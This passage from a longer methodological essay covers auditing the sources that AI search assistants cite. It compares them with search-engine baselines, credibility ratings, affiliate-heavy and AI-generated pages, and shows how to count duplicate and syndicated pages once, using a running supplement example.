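The chat model with Gensee beat the reasoning model with Tavily by only 0.2 points, and Jin and colleagues concluded that good search can replace advanced reasoning and even outperform it. But these totals don't follow the formula from the main test. Applying that formula to the eight grades gives the chat model 79.0 with Tavily and 85.4 with Gensee, and the reasoning model 85.6 with Tavily and 83.4 with Gensee, which puts the reasoning model with Tavily slightly ahead.

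Under both calculations, the chat model's sources improved by about six points when only the search tool changed. An assistant can therefore cite better or worse sources than its competitors because of its search system, even if their language models treat the pages identically.

The reasoning model did well with Tavily for a different reason. In one example, a user wanted a laptop that met several requirements, and Tavily returned pages that focused on only one of them. The chat model used these pages, while the reasoning model searched again for the missing requirements. This improved source selection by covering more of the question, not by screening out weak evidence.

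Better sources didn't reliably go with better answers. GPT-5 did best on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one page. But GPT-4o had the worst answers despite having better sources than most of the assistants, and Perplexity tied for third with some of the weakest sources. The numbers of correct answers are very small. The percentages look like fractions of about 60 answers per system, which would mean GPT-5 got eleven right and GPT-4o three. Jin and colleagues also compared these answers with source scores from all 100 questions, not just the HotpotQA ones.

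On the debate questions, GPT-5 covered different perspectives best but scored only 0.38 for acknowledging that the question was in dispute, compared with 0.72 for Gemini 3 Flash. A reader could get an answer based on excellent sources and still not learn that informed people disagree about the question.

### Credibility ratings of websites

Other audits rated whole websites instead of reading the pages. This takes much less work, although a site's general reputation can be a poor guide to a particular page. Grossman and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that mostly reviews news outlets.

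Grossman and colleagues asked what each member of the US Congress, and each runner-up from the last election, was known for. Among rated sources, 10.6% of those from Google Search had medium or low credibility, compared with 11.4% for AI Overviews and 15.0% for Gemini. Gemini relied more on Fandom and Grokipedia than Google Search did, and both AI products cited government sites such as congress.gov less often. AI Overviews partly made up for this by citing more pages from the New York Times, Politico and AP News.

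The difference between Google Search and AI Overviews is too small to matter much. Gemini's gap is larger, at four points, but only about half of the sources had a credibility rating. Gemini's questionable share would be 7.5% if all the unrated sources were credible and 57.5% if none were. Neither extreme is likely, but the unrated sources could easily reverse the gap.

The team also tested the wider set of queries, comparing sources for the same query so that differences in topic wouldn't distort the result. Both AI products were less likely than Google Search to cite government and educational sites, but not significantly more likely to cite sites with security threats. Citing fewer government and educational sites might be a loss for medical questions, since health agencies and universities publish a lot of careful material, but it could be harmless if the assistants cite the underlying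 studies instead.

An average rating of the sources an answer cites can obscure the one that matters. Before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Google's AI Overview stated that Paul had won. It cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, gave that result. The answer would have been wrong even if most of the sources were credible.

Zhang and colleagues put the ratings on a scale from −10 to 10. The average was 4.4 for Bing and 2.5 for Google. Google AI Mode, Grok, Perplexity and Copilot averaged between 2.8 and 3.2. ChatGPT, which also rounds to 2.5, was just below Google, and Gemini averaged 2.2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI search products do not outperform search engines on credibility. That is true in comparison with Bing, but four of the six AI products scored higher than Google.

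Bing's lead may not mean much either, because its own site, bing.com, made up 28% of the websites it returned and scored 6.3. Wikipedia made up 41% of Gemini's citations and scored −0.9, in the less credible half of the scale. If that 41% is a share of the rated citations, the rest of Gemini's sources averaged about 4.3, almost the same as Bing's. Gemini's sources could therefore be the least credible in the study or among the most credible, depending largely on how one rates Wikipedia.

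### Companies, reviewers and forums

Chen and colleagues used 300 questions about consumer electronics and sorted sources by who had published them. They used GPT-4o for the sorting, which is a slight concern because it was also one of the assistants being tested, but they checked a random sample by hand and found high agreement.

| | Independent media and reviews | Social media and forums | Company sites |
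|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 41% | 34% | 26% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65% | 1% | about 34% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 8% | about 35% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 50% | about 11% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | about 8% | 46% |

(The figures marked "about" are what remains after subtracting the other two.)

The assistants' choices look partly like good source selection. They cited more independent reviews than Google did and far fewer forum posts, and a professional review is usually better evidence about a laptop than an anonymous comment. But all four assistants also cited more company sites, which made up 52% to 68% of their citations when users wanted to buy something. A manufacturer's page is a good source for the price of its headphones, but not for whether they are better than a competitor's.

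In the supplement example, an assistant that behaved this way would drop the testimonials and keep many of the shop pages. Both kinds of page are mostly favourable, so the mix of stances might hardly change.

Chen and colleagues also found that the assistants cited newer pages than Google did. The median page about consumer electronics was 62 days old for Claude and 130 for Google, and the median page about cars was 148 days old for Claude and 493 for Google. They could find a date for only 44% of Google's car pages, so the exact size of that gap is doubtful, but Jin and colleagues also gave Google the lowest grade for freshness. Newer pages are usually better for questions about phones, but not obviously for questions about colds, where a large trial from ten years ago may be more useful than anything published this month.

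### Causes other than curation and slant

Publishers can keep their pages out of an assistant's citations. Websites use a robots.txt file to tell crawlers which pages they may use, and Google lets sites refuse the Google-Extended crawler if they don't want Gemini to train on their content or cite it. Grossman and colleagues never saw 21 publishers in Gemini's citations, including Reuters, the BBC, the New York Times and Wiley, although Google Search had returned each of them for at least 20 different queries. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Yelp and Tripadvisor also block the crawler and got no citations, so the effect is not limited to sources that most people would consider good.

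Blocking could explain Gemini's credibility figures without any preference for weak sources. Suppose a product starts with Google's rated sources on politicians, 10.6% of which are questionable, and loses a third of the reliable ones because their publishers block it. The questionable share rises to 10.6 / (10.6 + 59.6), or 15.1%, almost exactly Gemini's figure. This shows only that blocking could produce that figure by itself. Publishers' robots.txt files are public, so an auditor can check which sites block the product and remove them from the baseline.

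AI Overviews were significantly less likely than Google Search to cite sites that refuse Google-Extended, even though Google says that refusing it has no effect on AI Overviews. These sites may share some other trait that makes AI Overviews less likely to cite them.

An AI company that licenses a publisher's work gets pages its competitors may not be able to use. Grossman and colleagues recommend more of these deals, along with schemes such as paying a publisher each time a crawler visits. They argue that answers will get worse if reputable publishers keep blocking AI companies or go out of business. If deals become common, two assistants with identical standards for choosing sources could cite different newspapers because their owners signed different contracts.

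The preference AI Overviews show for google.com and YouTube may be a deliberate commercial choice, or Google's own material may just be easier for it to process. Grossman and colleagues found a smaller preference for YouTube in Gemini. Either preference could shift the mix of stances in the cited sources if, for example, YouTube videos are more positive about supplements than web pages are.

Readability might also affect which pages assistants cite. Zhang and colleagues compared samples of pages and found that, by a standard formula, those from AI search required about 14.6 years of schooling to read, against 18.2 for those from ordinary search. The two distributions overlapped heavily, so any tendency is modest at most. In the supplement example, medical trials are harder to read than shop pages, so a preference for readable text would push the assistant towards favourable pages, which is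 the opposite direction from the 40-point gap.

The model's existing knowledge is harder to classify. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o excerpts from web pages and asked it to rank well-known products and brands, an average of 16% of the names in its rankings appeared in none of the excerpts. It had evidently added them from memory. A model that has already learned an answer might choose citations that agree with it. That would count as slant even if nobody at the company intended it, but a fairly mild problem if the model had learned its answer from good evidence.

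## What search results and web corpora over-represent

A page gets into a search baseline only if somebody publishes it, a crawler (a program that collects web pages) downloads it, and the search engine ranks it highly enough. None of these steps selects mainly for the quality of a page's evidence, so a baseline can easily contain many pages that a careful assistant should skip.

### How a page gets into a baseline

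People publish web pages partly to make money. Sites with affiliate links earn a commission when readers buy through them, so a page that recommends a supplement can make money, while a page that advises against it usually can't. Writing a page also costs far less than running a clinical trial. The web therefore tends to have more favourable pages than the evidence justifies, even if nobody lies. Databases of medical papers also tend to over-represent favourable results, because trials that find an effect are more likely to be published.

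Web crawls miss some of what people publish. Many researchers use Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, as their reference corpus. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, could extract at least 500 characters of text from only 58% of Common Crawl's captures since 2019. Common Crawl doesn't load pages in a browser, so it gets little text from sites that build their pages in the browser, as He and Govindan note in *DeGenTWeb* (2026).

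Those losses may have little to do with quality, but whether a site blocks AI crawlers is related to its quality. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) cites research showing that reputable news sites block these crawlers more often than sites that spread misinformation do. In the Columbia Journalism Review's tests, several chatbots seemed to ignore such blocks (*We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News*). An assistant might therefore cite a good newspaper article that the auditor's corpus doesn't contain.

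Search-engine optimization (SEO) means adjusting a page so that it ranks higher in search results. SEO isn't always bad. *It's the worst quality results on Google I've seen* (Confino, 2024) gives the example of people in a hurricane's path, who need the weather service at the top of their results. But a shop can pay for SEO as easily as a hospital can, and it has more to gain from each visitor.

### Product reviews on three search engines

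In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) studied product reviews in search results. They wrote 7,392 queries, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", and collected the top 20 results for each from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo, once in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. They got Google's results through Startpage, a privacy service that passes them on.

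For comparison, they ran the same queries through a keyword search of 200 million popular pages from the ClueWeb22 web archive. The search used BM25, a formula that scores a page by how often it contains the query's words, gives rare words more weight, and adjusts for the page's length. It doesn't use links or a site's reputation.

| Where the pages came from | Pages with affiliate links | Pages that looked like reviews |
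|---|---|---|
| ClueWeb22 as a whole | 2.35% | 7% |
| BM25 search of ClueWeb22 | 18% | 39% |
| Google (through Startpage) | 29% | 54% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 59% |
| Bing | 42% | 59% |

(The paper's abstract claims that the majority of search results use affiliate marketing, which these figures don't support. It may be true of the reviews alone.)

The 18% from the BM25 search is a fairer comparison than the 2.35% for the whole archive, because few pages in the archive are reviews. But the BM25 search still found fewer reviews than the commercial engines did. If every page with affiliate links were a review, about 46% of the BM25 reviews would have affiliate links, compared with 54% for Google and 71% for Bing. On this rough estimate, much of the gap between Google and BM25 comes from Google returning more reviews, while Bing's results are still clearly more commercial.

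Within the results, pages nearer the top had more affiliate links on average. The correlation between position and the average number of links across all pages at that position was −0.99. But for most of the year, the average on Google fell by only about 0.2 links per position, and the links on a particular page did not help predict its rank.

Higher-ranked pages were also longer, easier to read and more repetitive, which Bevendorff and colleagues treat as signs of low quality. I put less weight on this, because good health advice is often easy to read and longer texts repeat more words anyway. Their hand classification of sites is more convincing. Of the 45 sites that turned up most often in Google's results, only one specialised in real product tests, while seven were "review farms" that produce low-effort reviews in bulk and four were spam.

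Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking during the study. Spam sites often disappeared within two weeks of a change, and then affiliate pages slowly regained their positions. On Bing, the 95th percentile of affiliate links per page fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023, though it was still fairly high. An auditor could therefore get a noticeably cleaner baseline just after an update than just before one, so she should collect it on the same day as the assistant's answers.

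Google replied, Confino reports, that the study "looked narrowly at product review content" and didn't reflect the overall quality of search. It added that its results had improved over the year and were better than its competitors'. Both points are fair. Product reviews attract affiliate marketers unusually strongly, so an auditor shouldn't apply the 29% to a question about the causes of the First World War. But a question about whether a supplement works is much closer to a product review, because a favourable answer helps sell the supplement. The figures are also three years old, so an auditor needs to measure her own baseline.

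### How the choice of baseline can reverse the verdict

Suppose 18% of the pages an assistant cited for the same product queries had affiliate links. That share would be 24 percentage points below Bing's and 11 below Google's, so an auditor might conclude that the assistant avoids commercial reviews. It would equal the share in the BM25 search results. It would also be about 16 points above the share in ClueWeb22 as a whole, so another auditor could accuse the assistant of favouring commercial pages.

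The BM25 search isn't a neutral standard either, since half of the sites that appeared most often in its results were web shops and none specialised in real product tests. For the supplement question, switching to BM25 might replace affiliate reviews with shop pages and leave the mix of stances about the same.

Running both searches still makes sense. If the assistant differs from the commercial engine but matches the plain search, the engine's ranking probably explains the gap. If it differs from both by about the same amount, the auditor has to look for another explanation. The disagreement between Google and Bing is also a reason to include more than one commercial engine.

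### Machine-written pages in the corpus

Since Bevendorff and colleagues finished collecting their data, language models have made it much cheaper to fill a website. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026 (95% credible interval: 22.9% to 24.4%).

They used 71 Common Crawl snapshots going back to January 2019. In each one, they sorted websites into six tiers by how many important sites linked to them, sampled sites from every tier, and then sampled pages from those sites. This gave them 5.1 million pages, which they ran through software that detects AI text. Detectors make mistakes, so the share of pages that a detector flags isn't the share that contains AI text. The simplest correction is

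p = (f − a) / (b − a)

where f is the share of pages flagged, a is the share of human pages the detector wrongly flags, and b is the share of AI pages it catches. If a detector flags 20% of pages, wrongly flags 2% of human ones and catches 80% of AI ones, the corrected share is 0.18/0.78, or about 23%.

Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this with two detectors. They estimated the false alarm rate from pages archived before 2022, when there was very little AI text, and the miss rate from test texts of known origin. They let both rates vary by language, and let the false alarm rate also vary by features such as site type and text length. The interval accounts for uncertainty about the error rates but not for pages that Common Crawl never reaches.

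AI text isn't spread evenly. The estimated share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% on .com sites but about 6% on .gov and .edu sites. It ranged from 11.6% in the tier with the most important links to 27.5% in the tier with the fewest. A search engine that favours well-linked sites should therefore return less AI text than a random draw from the crawl. An assistant that prefers government and university pages would also cite less of it, even without checking who or what wrote each page.

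He and Govindan counted whole websites instead. They scored 15 pages with enough English prose from each site with a detector, then used the spread of scores to decide whether the site was mostly machine-written. Combining 15 pages is more reliable than judging one, and the method wrongly flagged only 0.12% of sites from 2014, before modern language models. It classed 20.9% of the sites that Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026 as mostly machine-written, up from 2.0% in late 2022. The team dated each site by its earliest sampled page, so these figures cover newer sites. Across the whole sample, which goes back to 2020, the share was 7.3%.

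Researchers sent 10,000 how-to questions to Bing in 2025 to see how often searchers encounter machine-written sites. Of the sites they could classify, 13.6% were mostly machine-written, and 44% of the questions had at least one such site in the top ten results. Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than the others, with a median position of 12 compared with 11.

The true figures are probably higher, because the detector performs poorly on output from newer models. It missed all 67 sites that the team made in September 2026 with the latest version of Wix, a commercial website builder.

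### What happens when AI pages compete in a search

Search results can also contain a higher share of AI text than the corpus they come from. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested this with 1,000 questions and ten Google results for each. They had a small language model combine the content of those results into new articles, with keywords to help the articles rank. Then they added the articles to the pool one at a time, up to twenty per question, and searched it with BM25 and with a language model that ranked the pages.

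When two-thirds of the pool was synthetic, about 80% of the top ten results were too, whether BM25 or the language model ranked them. Random selection would have given 67%. Answer accuracy hardly changed, staying at 68% with BM25 and rising from 68% to 70% with the language model. Someone who checked only the answers wouldn't have noticed that most of the human-written sources had gone.

A second set of articles contained deliberate errors, such as wrong names and numbers. With the same proportion of synthetic pages, these flawed articles made up 19% of the top ten results under BM25 but less than 0.1% under the language model. An assistant with a good reranker could therefore differ sharply from a keyword baseline just because it filtered out false pages.

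This is a simulation, and the prompts helped the synthetic articles win. The same is true of experiments by Graphite, a search-marketing firm, that used AI answers as new reference pages for later searches. The range of answers began to shift, but Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) cautions that this doesn't prove real AI search is collapsing.

### AI pages among the assistants' own citations

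Choosing different sources hasn't kept AI assistants from citing AI-generated pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, including some about supplements. Of the 19,154 cited pages the researchers could read, a detector classed about 16% as AI-generated. The share was 28% for Copilot, 15% for Gemini, 9% for Perplexity and 7% for ChatGPT. The detector had missed about 31% of articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it missed the same share here and flagged no human-written pages, the true share would be about 23%.

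Without search results as a baseline, these figures can't show whether assistants prefer AI-generated pages or just find a lot of them. Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, using questions about subjects such as health and money. They found that Google's AI Overviews cited AI-generated pages more often than human-written ones at the same search rank. Most of the difference came from cited pages that weren't in the retrieved results.

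In a similar study, Lambert's *10.4% of AI Overview Citations are AI-Generated* estimates that the AI share was 7.7% among AI Overview citations that also appeared in Google's top 100 results and 12.8% among those that didn't. The study comes from Originality.ai, which sells AI detectors and benefits if people worry about AI text. The company may also be connected to the academic study, since Hypertext's *AI content is starting to flood the top Google Search results* (2024), an article about Originality.ai's research, quotes Jonathan Gillham, who co-wrote that study.

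How a study defines an AI page matters even more than which detector it uses. *AI Overviews Cite AI-Generated Content More Than Human Writing*, published by Ahrefs, which sells SEO tools, counts pages with any AI assistance and finds that they make up 87.8% of citations. Under that definition, avoiding AI text would mean avoiding most of the web.

### Whether AI authorship is a mark of low quality

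One reason to distrust AI-written pages is that they add no evidence beyond their sources. A language model can't run the drug trial it describes, and it may describe the trial wrongly. Machine-written sites are also more often commercial. In a Common Crawl sample, He and Govindan found a clear financial incentive behind about 80% of the mostly machine-written sites, compared with 60% of the others. One advertising account was linked to 18 sites with more than 290,000 posts in total.

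But these objections apply to careless or commercial pages, and people write plenty of those. A researcher doesn't weaken her trial by using a language model to tidy her English. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, 67% of the synthetic articles agreed with the reference answer, compared with 52% of the Google results they drew on, partly because each article combined several pages and so had more chances to include the answer. Of the articles with planted errors, which a language model also wrote, 38% agreed with it.

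I think it makes sense to check a page because AI wrote it, but that is a poor reason to exclude it. It's more useful to ask whether the page identifies a real study and reports it correctly. Twenty accurate articles about one trial still provide only one trial's worth of evidence, whether people or AI wrote them.

### Why a poor baseline doesn't clear the assistant

If many of the 70 favourable pages in the supplement example were affiliate reviews, an auditor would have less reason to treat the 40-point gap as a sign of bias, but she still wouldn't have evidence that the assistant chose its sources well.

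Suppose, using made-up numbers, that with a clean baseline 60% of assistants slanted against supplements would produce a gap this large, but only 5% of assistants that curate their sources would. The gap would then be twelve times as likely from a slanted assistant. With a baseline full of affiliate pages, perhaps 50% of the assistants that curate would produce it too. The ratio would fall to 60/50, or 1.2, so the gap would hardly favour either explanation.

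The proportion of junk in the baseline doesn't show whether the assistant dropped the affiliate pages because they were weak or because they were favourable. To find out, the auditor has to examine the pages the assistant cited and the better ones it passed over.

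## Counting copied and syndicated pages once

Websites republish press releases, news-agency stories and each other's articles, so a search baseline can contain the same report many times. In the supplement example, 40 of the 70 favourable pages copy one press release, and 6 of the 30 unfavourable pages copy one wire story (an article that a news agency supplies to many outlets). If the auditor counts the press release and the wire story once each, more than a third of the 40-point gap disappears.

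### Why copies add little evidence

In section 265 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein mentions a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure its stories are true. Wittgenstein was discussing whether one memory can confirm another, and Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations links the newspapers to the idea that a justification must appeal to something independent. A second copy isn't independent, because it would carry the same story even if the story were false.

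The philosopher Alvin Goldman makes a similar point with probabilities in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). (He is not the Eric Goldman who defended search engine bias.) He asks whether a novice choosing between disagreeing experts should side with the larger group. If that group is a guru and followers who believe whatever he believes, the followers add nothing to the guru's own opinion, however many there are.

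Let H be the claim that the supplement works, and let X and Y be two sources' reports that it does. The likelihood ratio for both reports together is

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)]

The first bracket is the ratio for X alone, and the second is what Y adds. If Y is a website that reprints every press release, the second bracket is 1/1. If Y reprints 40% of them regardless of accuracy, the second bracket is 0.4/0.4, which is also 1. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector". Y adds evidence only if it is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

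A positive result from the trial described earlier had a likelihood ratio of 16. If forty websites only repeat that result, the ratio is still 16. A second, independent trial with the same error rates and the same result would raise the combined ratio to 256.

A source can draw on another and still be useful. Alvin Goldman allows for a second source that hears the first one's reasons, looks for problems the first never considered, and agrees only after ruling them out. A science journalist who reads the trial behind a press release and checks its numbers can therefore add something, even if she learned of the trial only from the press release.

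### Replies to Goldman

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows nothing about how two experts are connected may presume they are independent, and so may count how many experts agree after all. Goldman answered that people in the same field very often share influences. His answer is even more convincing for web pages. *The Impact of Main Content Extraction on Near-Duplicate Detection* (Fröbe, Hagen and colleagues, 2021) cites older studies that found about 30% of them to be near-duplicates.

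In *When Experts Disagree* (2006), David Coady agrees that judging a claim by how many people accept it is often a bad idea, but he denies that Goldman's principle is true in general. He argues that the formal argument for the principle depends on an illegitimate assumption, and that the examples of gurus and rumours are unconvincing.

Copies may have some value as evidence because people choose what to copy. An editor who knows nothing about supplements may still have a good idea of which press offices exaggerate. Suppose a press office is equally likely to be careful or careless. Either kind would announce a real benefit 80% of the time. If there is no benefit, a careful office still announces one 10% of the time and a careless office 50%. The announcement alone has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.30, or about 2.7.

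Suppose an editor reprints 60% of what careful offices send and 20% of what careless ones send. The announcement and the reprint together have a ratio of 4, up from 2.7 for the announcement alone. If three such editors, each deciding separately, all reprint it, the ratio is 7. More reprints can never raise it above 8, the figure for an office that is certainly careful, because they are evidence only about the office. Forty independent announcements with a ratio of 2.7 each would have a combined ratio of more than 10¹⁷.

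Editors who prefer careful offices are more likely to reprint true announcements than false ones, so this isn't a counterexample to Goldman's formula. If the editors were selective, an auditor who counts 40 reprints as exactly one source slightly underestimates their evidence, but many sites that reprint press releases are not selective at all.

### Kinds of repetition

| Kind of page | What it shares with the other pages | Does comparing the wording find it? |
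|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Every word | Yes |
| Near-duplicate | Almost every word, apart from small edits, dates or menus | Usually |
| Syndicated wire story | An agency's reporting, often with a new headline or some paragraphs cut | Usually, unless the outlet cut or rewrote a lot |
| AI paraphrase | The content, but few of the phrases | Rarely |
| Separately written page about the same study | Only the evidence | No |

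The categories overlap, since a lightly edited wire story is a near-duplicate. Researchers disagree about how much two near-duplicates may differ. Fröbe, Hagen and colleagues describe strict definitions that allow only trivial differences, such as timestamps and visitor counts. They prefer a looser definition by Bernstein and Zobel, under which two pages are near-duplicates if either would give a user the same information for every reasonable query.

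A separately written page about the same study adds no new participants, though its author may have explained the trial well or spotted a flaw in it. An auditor who wants to know how much evidence supports each answer therefore has to trace pages to their studies as well as compare their wording.

### Finding copies by their wording

To compare two pages, a program first extracts their text and splits it into shingles, which are overlapping runs of a few words. For example, the three-word shingles in "The trial found no benefit" are "the trial found", "trial found no" and "found no benefit". The program then calculates the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of shingles, a measure auditors also use to compare lists of sources.

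For example, a press release might contain the sentence "A new trial found that the supplement prevents colds in adults." The sentence has nine three-word shingles. The table compares it with sentences from four other pages.

| Sentence on the other page | Shared shingles | Distinct shingles in the two sentences | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new trial found that the supplement prevents colds in adults under 40 | 9 | 11 | 0.82 |
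| A new trial found that the supplement never prevents colds in adults | 7 | 12 | 0.58 |
| A new study found that the supplement prevents colds in adults | 6 | 12 | 0.50 |
| Adults who took the supplement caught fewer colds | 0 | 15 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the program would match only the first sentence to the press release. At 0.55, it would also match the sentence with the opposite meaning but miss the one that only replaces "trial" with "study". It would miss the paraphrase at any threshold above zero.

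Similarity scores are less sensitive to single-word changes when whole articles are compared. In a 400-word article with eight-word shingles, changing one word in the middle leaves a similarity of about 0.96. Copies with harmless edits therefore still match, but an added "never" also barely changes the score, so the auditor should check that two pages have the same stance before she merges them.

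A baseline of 100 pages has only 4,950 pairs, and a computer can compare them all. A corpus of a million pages has about 500 billion pairs, so researchers use a shortcut such as MinHash. A hash function gives each shingle an effectively random number that is the same wherever the shingle appears, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each page. Every shingle in two pages' combined set is equally likely to get the smallest number, and the pages' smallest numbers match only if both pages contain that shingle. The chance of a match therefore equals their Jaccard similarity. With 200 hash functions, two pages with a similarity of 0.8 would match on about 160, and the estimated similarity would have a standard error of 0.03.

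Another shortcut, SimHash, reduces each page to a 64-bit fingerprint and treats two pages as near-duplicates if their fingerprints differ in at most three bits. Webis, a German research network, has published lists of near-duplicates found this way in two ClueWeb archives and two Common Crawl snapshots. An auditor who uses one of these four collections as her reference corpus can start from its list.

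Finally, the program groups matching pairs into clusters. The simplest rule puts pages in the same cluster if a chain of matches connects them. But if each of twenty sites lightly edits the version before it, the first and last may have little in common. Requiring every page to match one central page avoids this but splits some real clusters.

### Choosing what text to compare

Menus and advertisements can make two copies of an article look different, or make two articles on one site look alike. Programs that extract only the main text are supposed to fix this. To test them, Fröbe, Hagen and colleagues took 186,819 pairs of archived pages that should have had the same content because their site owners had listed the same main address for both. They compared results from four such programs with results from the full text, using eight-word shingles (overlapping runs of eight words), and judged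 900 pairs by hand.

One of the programs, Boilerpipe, extracted texts with nothing in common from 26% of the pairs. But in one hand-checked sample, it extracted identical text from half of the true near-duplicates. Comparing the full text found fewer, but every pair in that sample with identical full text was a near-duplicate. When the two methods gave very different results, the full-text comparison was nearly always right.

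For an audit, it seems sensible to merge pages automatically when their full text matches, and to use main-text extraction to find other possible duplicates for a person to read. With 100 pages, this shouldn't take long.

To find paraphrased copies, software can compare the meaning of two pages instead of their words, but independent reports of separate trials may also mean nearly the same thing. Unusual shared details are better evidence of copying. Two pages that give the same wrong year for a trial, or quote the same sentence from the same executive, probably have a common source. To identify pages about the same study, the auditor can look for a matching trial registration number or journal reference.

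### Evidence from search research

TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, is a long-running series of evaluations in which research teams run their search systems on the same questions and documents, and human assessors grade the results. For its 2022 deep learning track, the organisers grouped a collection of 138 million passages into clusters of near-duplicates. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the TREC 2022 Deep Learning Track*, list four ways of handling the copies:

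- Do nothing, as in earlier years, and let assessors grade some copies more than once.
- Remove the copies from the collection before anyone searches it.
- Remove them from each system's results, keeping one passage per cluster.
- Leave them in the results and give every copy the grade of the one passage that an assessor read.

They compared only the last two. The nDCG@10 score, which gives more credit for relevant passages near the top, barely changed. The share of relevant passages in the top ten was somewhat higher with the copies left in, because systems had retrieved several copies of the same relevant passage. The order of the systems mostly stayed the same.

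This is reassuring for somebody choosing the best search system, because copies tend to affect all the systems similarly. But in an audit of stance mix, copies distort the result whenever one side has more of them. For one TREC question, assessors had graded 4 distinct passages as "highly relevant", and giving their copies the same grade raised the number to 42,396. If that had been a disputed question, almost any count of passages would have measured how often one text had been copied.

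Fröbe, Hagen and colleagues give a similar example from the ClueWeb09 archive. One question had 47 relevant documents, but 40 were near-duplicates of a single Wikipedia article, so only eight were distinct.

Removing copies also saves grading work. In 2021, 1,715 of the track's 10,828 passage grades went to duplicates. In 2022, duplicates' share was about 2%, and Craswell and colleagues estimate that the savings let them use 76 questions instead of 64.

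Copies can also change how a search engine ranks pages. Fröbe, Bevendorff and colleagues (2020), in *Sampling Bias Due to Near-Duplicates in Learning to Rank*, trained ranking programs on ClueWeb09 data with varying numbers of near-duplicates and found that the duplicates made the programs less effective. They also varied the number of Wikipedia copies in the training data and showed that the programs could learn to rank near-duplicates higher. A baseline taken from such a program's results might contain a larger share of copies than the corpus does.

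Commercial search engines reduce double counting by hiding copies. Google tries to show only the best version from a set of near-duplicates, so a Google baseline should contain fewer obvious copies than a search of a raw archive. The copies that remain have probably been edited, which also makes them harder for the auditor to detect.

### The effective number of sources

Counting a cluster as one source is right if every page in it would be wrong in exactly the same cases. When pages are only partly dependent, statisticians use the effective number of sources:

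n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of pages and r is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. If each page were a measurement with variance σ², their average would have variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, compared with σ²/n if the measurements were independent. The effective number is how many independent measurements would give an average with the same variance as the correlated pages.

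If r = 1, 40 pages count as 1. If r = 0.5, they count as 40/20.5, or about 2. Adding more pages hardly helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1/r. Even a thousand pages with a correlation of 0.5 would count as just under 2.

An auditor can't measure r directly from a pair of web pages, and it isn't their textual similarity. Two articles about one trial may share no shingles, but both will be wrong if the trial was wrong. Sources can also make the same mistakes without copying anything. *Value of independence between experts* argues that groups with a greater range of critical viewpoints are less likely to accept a false hypothesis, which suggests that ten reviewers with identical training should count as fewer than ten independent reviewers. The auditor therefore has to try several values of r and see whether the answer changes.

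### Collapsing the supplement baseline

In the supplement baseline, the 40 press-release pages count as 1, so with the other 30 there are 31 favourable pages. The 6 wire-story pages also count as 1, so with the other 24 there are 25 unfavourable pages. The favourable share falls from 70% to 31/56, or about 55%. None of the assistant's ten citations copies another, so its favourable share stays at 30% and the gap falls from 40 percentage points to about 25.

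| r within each cluster | Press-release pages count as | Wire-story pages count as | Favourable share of baseline | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no collapsing) | 40 | 6 | 70% | 40 |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 4 | 58% | 28 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 55% | 25 |
| 1 (full collapsing) | 1 | 1 | 55% | 25 |

The exact value of r, the correlation between pages in a cluster, matters little here. Most of the reduction would remain even if r were only 0.1, which would make the pages almost independent.

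After collapsing the copies, the auditor can also no longer confidently rule out chance with only one question and ten citations. Random selection from the collapsed baseline would produce three or fewer favourable pages out of ten about 10% of the time, compared with 1% for the original baseline.

The detector has to catch copies equally well on both sides. If newspapers had rewritten the wire story so heavily that the detector missed it, the auditor would have 31 favourable pages and 30 unfavourable ones. The gap would look like 21 points instead of 25, only because newspapers edit more than supplement shops do. She should read a sample of the unmerged pages on each side to check for this.

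### Merging too much and matching too little

Merging pages too aggressively can erase real replications. Reports of two trials by the same research group may describe their methods in nearly identical words, and a program could easily cluster them together even though the trials had different participants. This would be a serious mistake, because a successful replication is some of the best evidence a reader can get. The auditor should treat similar text only as a sign that two reports may cover the same trial, and check the registration numbers, dates and participants to confirm it. If the trials are separate, she should count both, perhaps with a small r because the same team could have repeated an error.

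An assistant can also seem to depart from the baseline because it cites an original where the search returned a copy. For example, one of its unfavourable citations might be the wire story on the news agency's own site, while the baseline has only the six newspaper versions. If the other nine citations were all in the baseline, comparing web addresses would put containment at 9/10, even though the search results included the content of all ten. The auditor can avoid this by clustering the cited and baseline pages together and counting a match when both lists have a page from the same cluster. Containment would then be 10/10. If no two citations were from the same cluster, the Jaccard similarity would rise from 9/101 (0.09) to 10/56 (0.18).

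## Measuring the quality of a source

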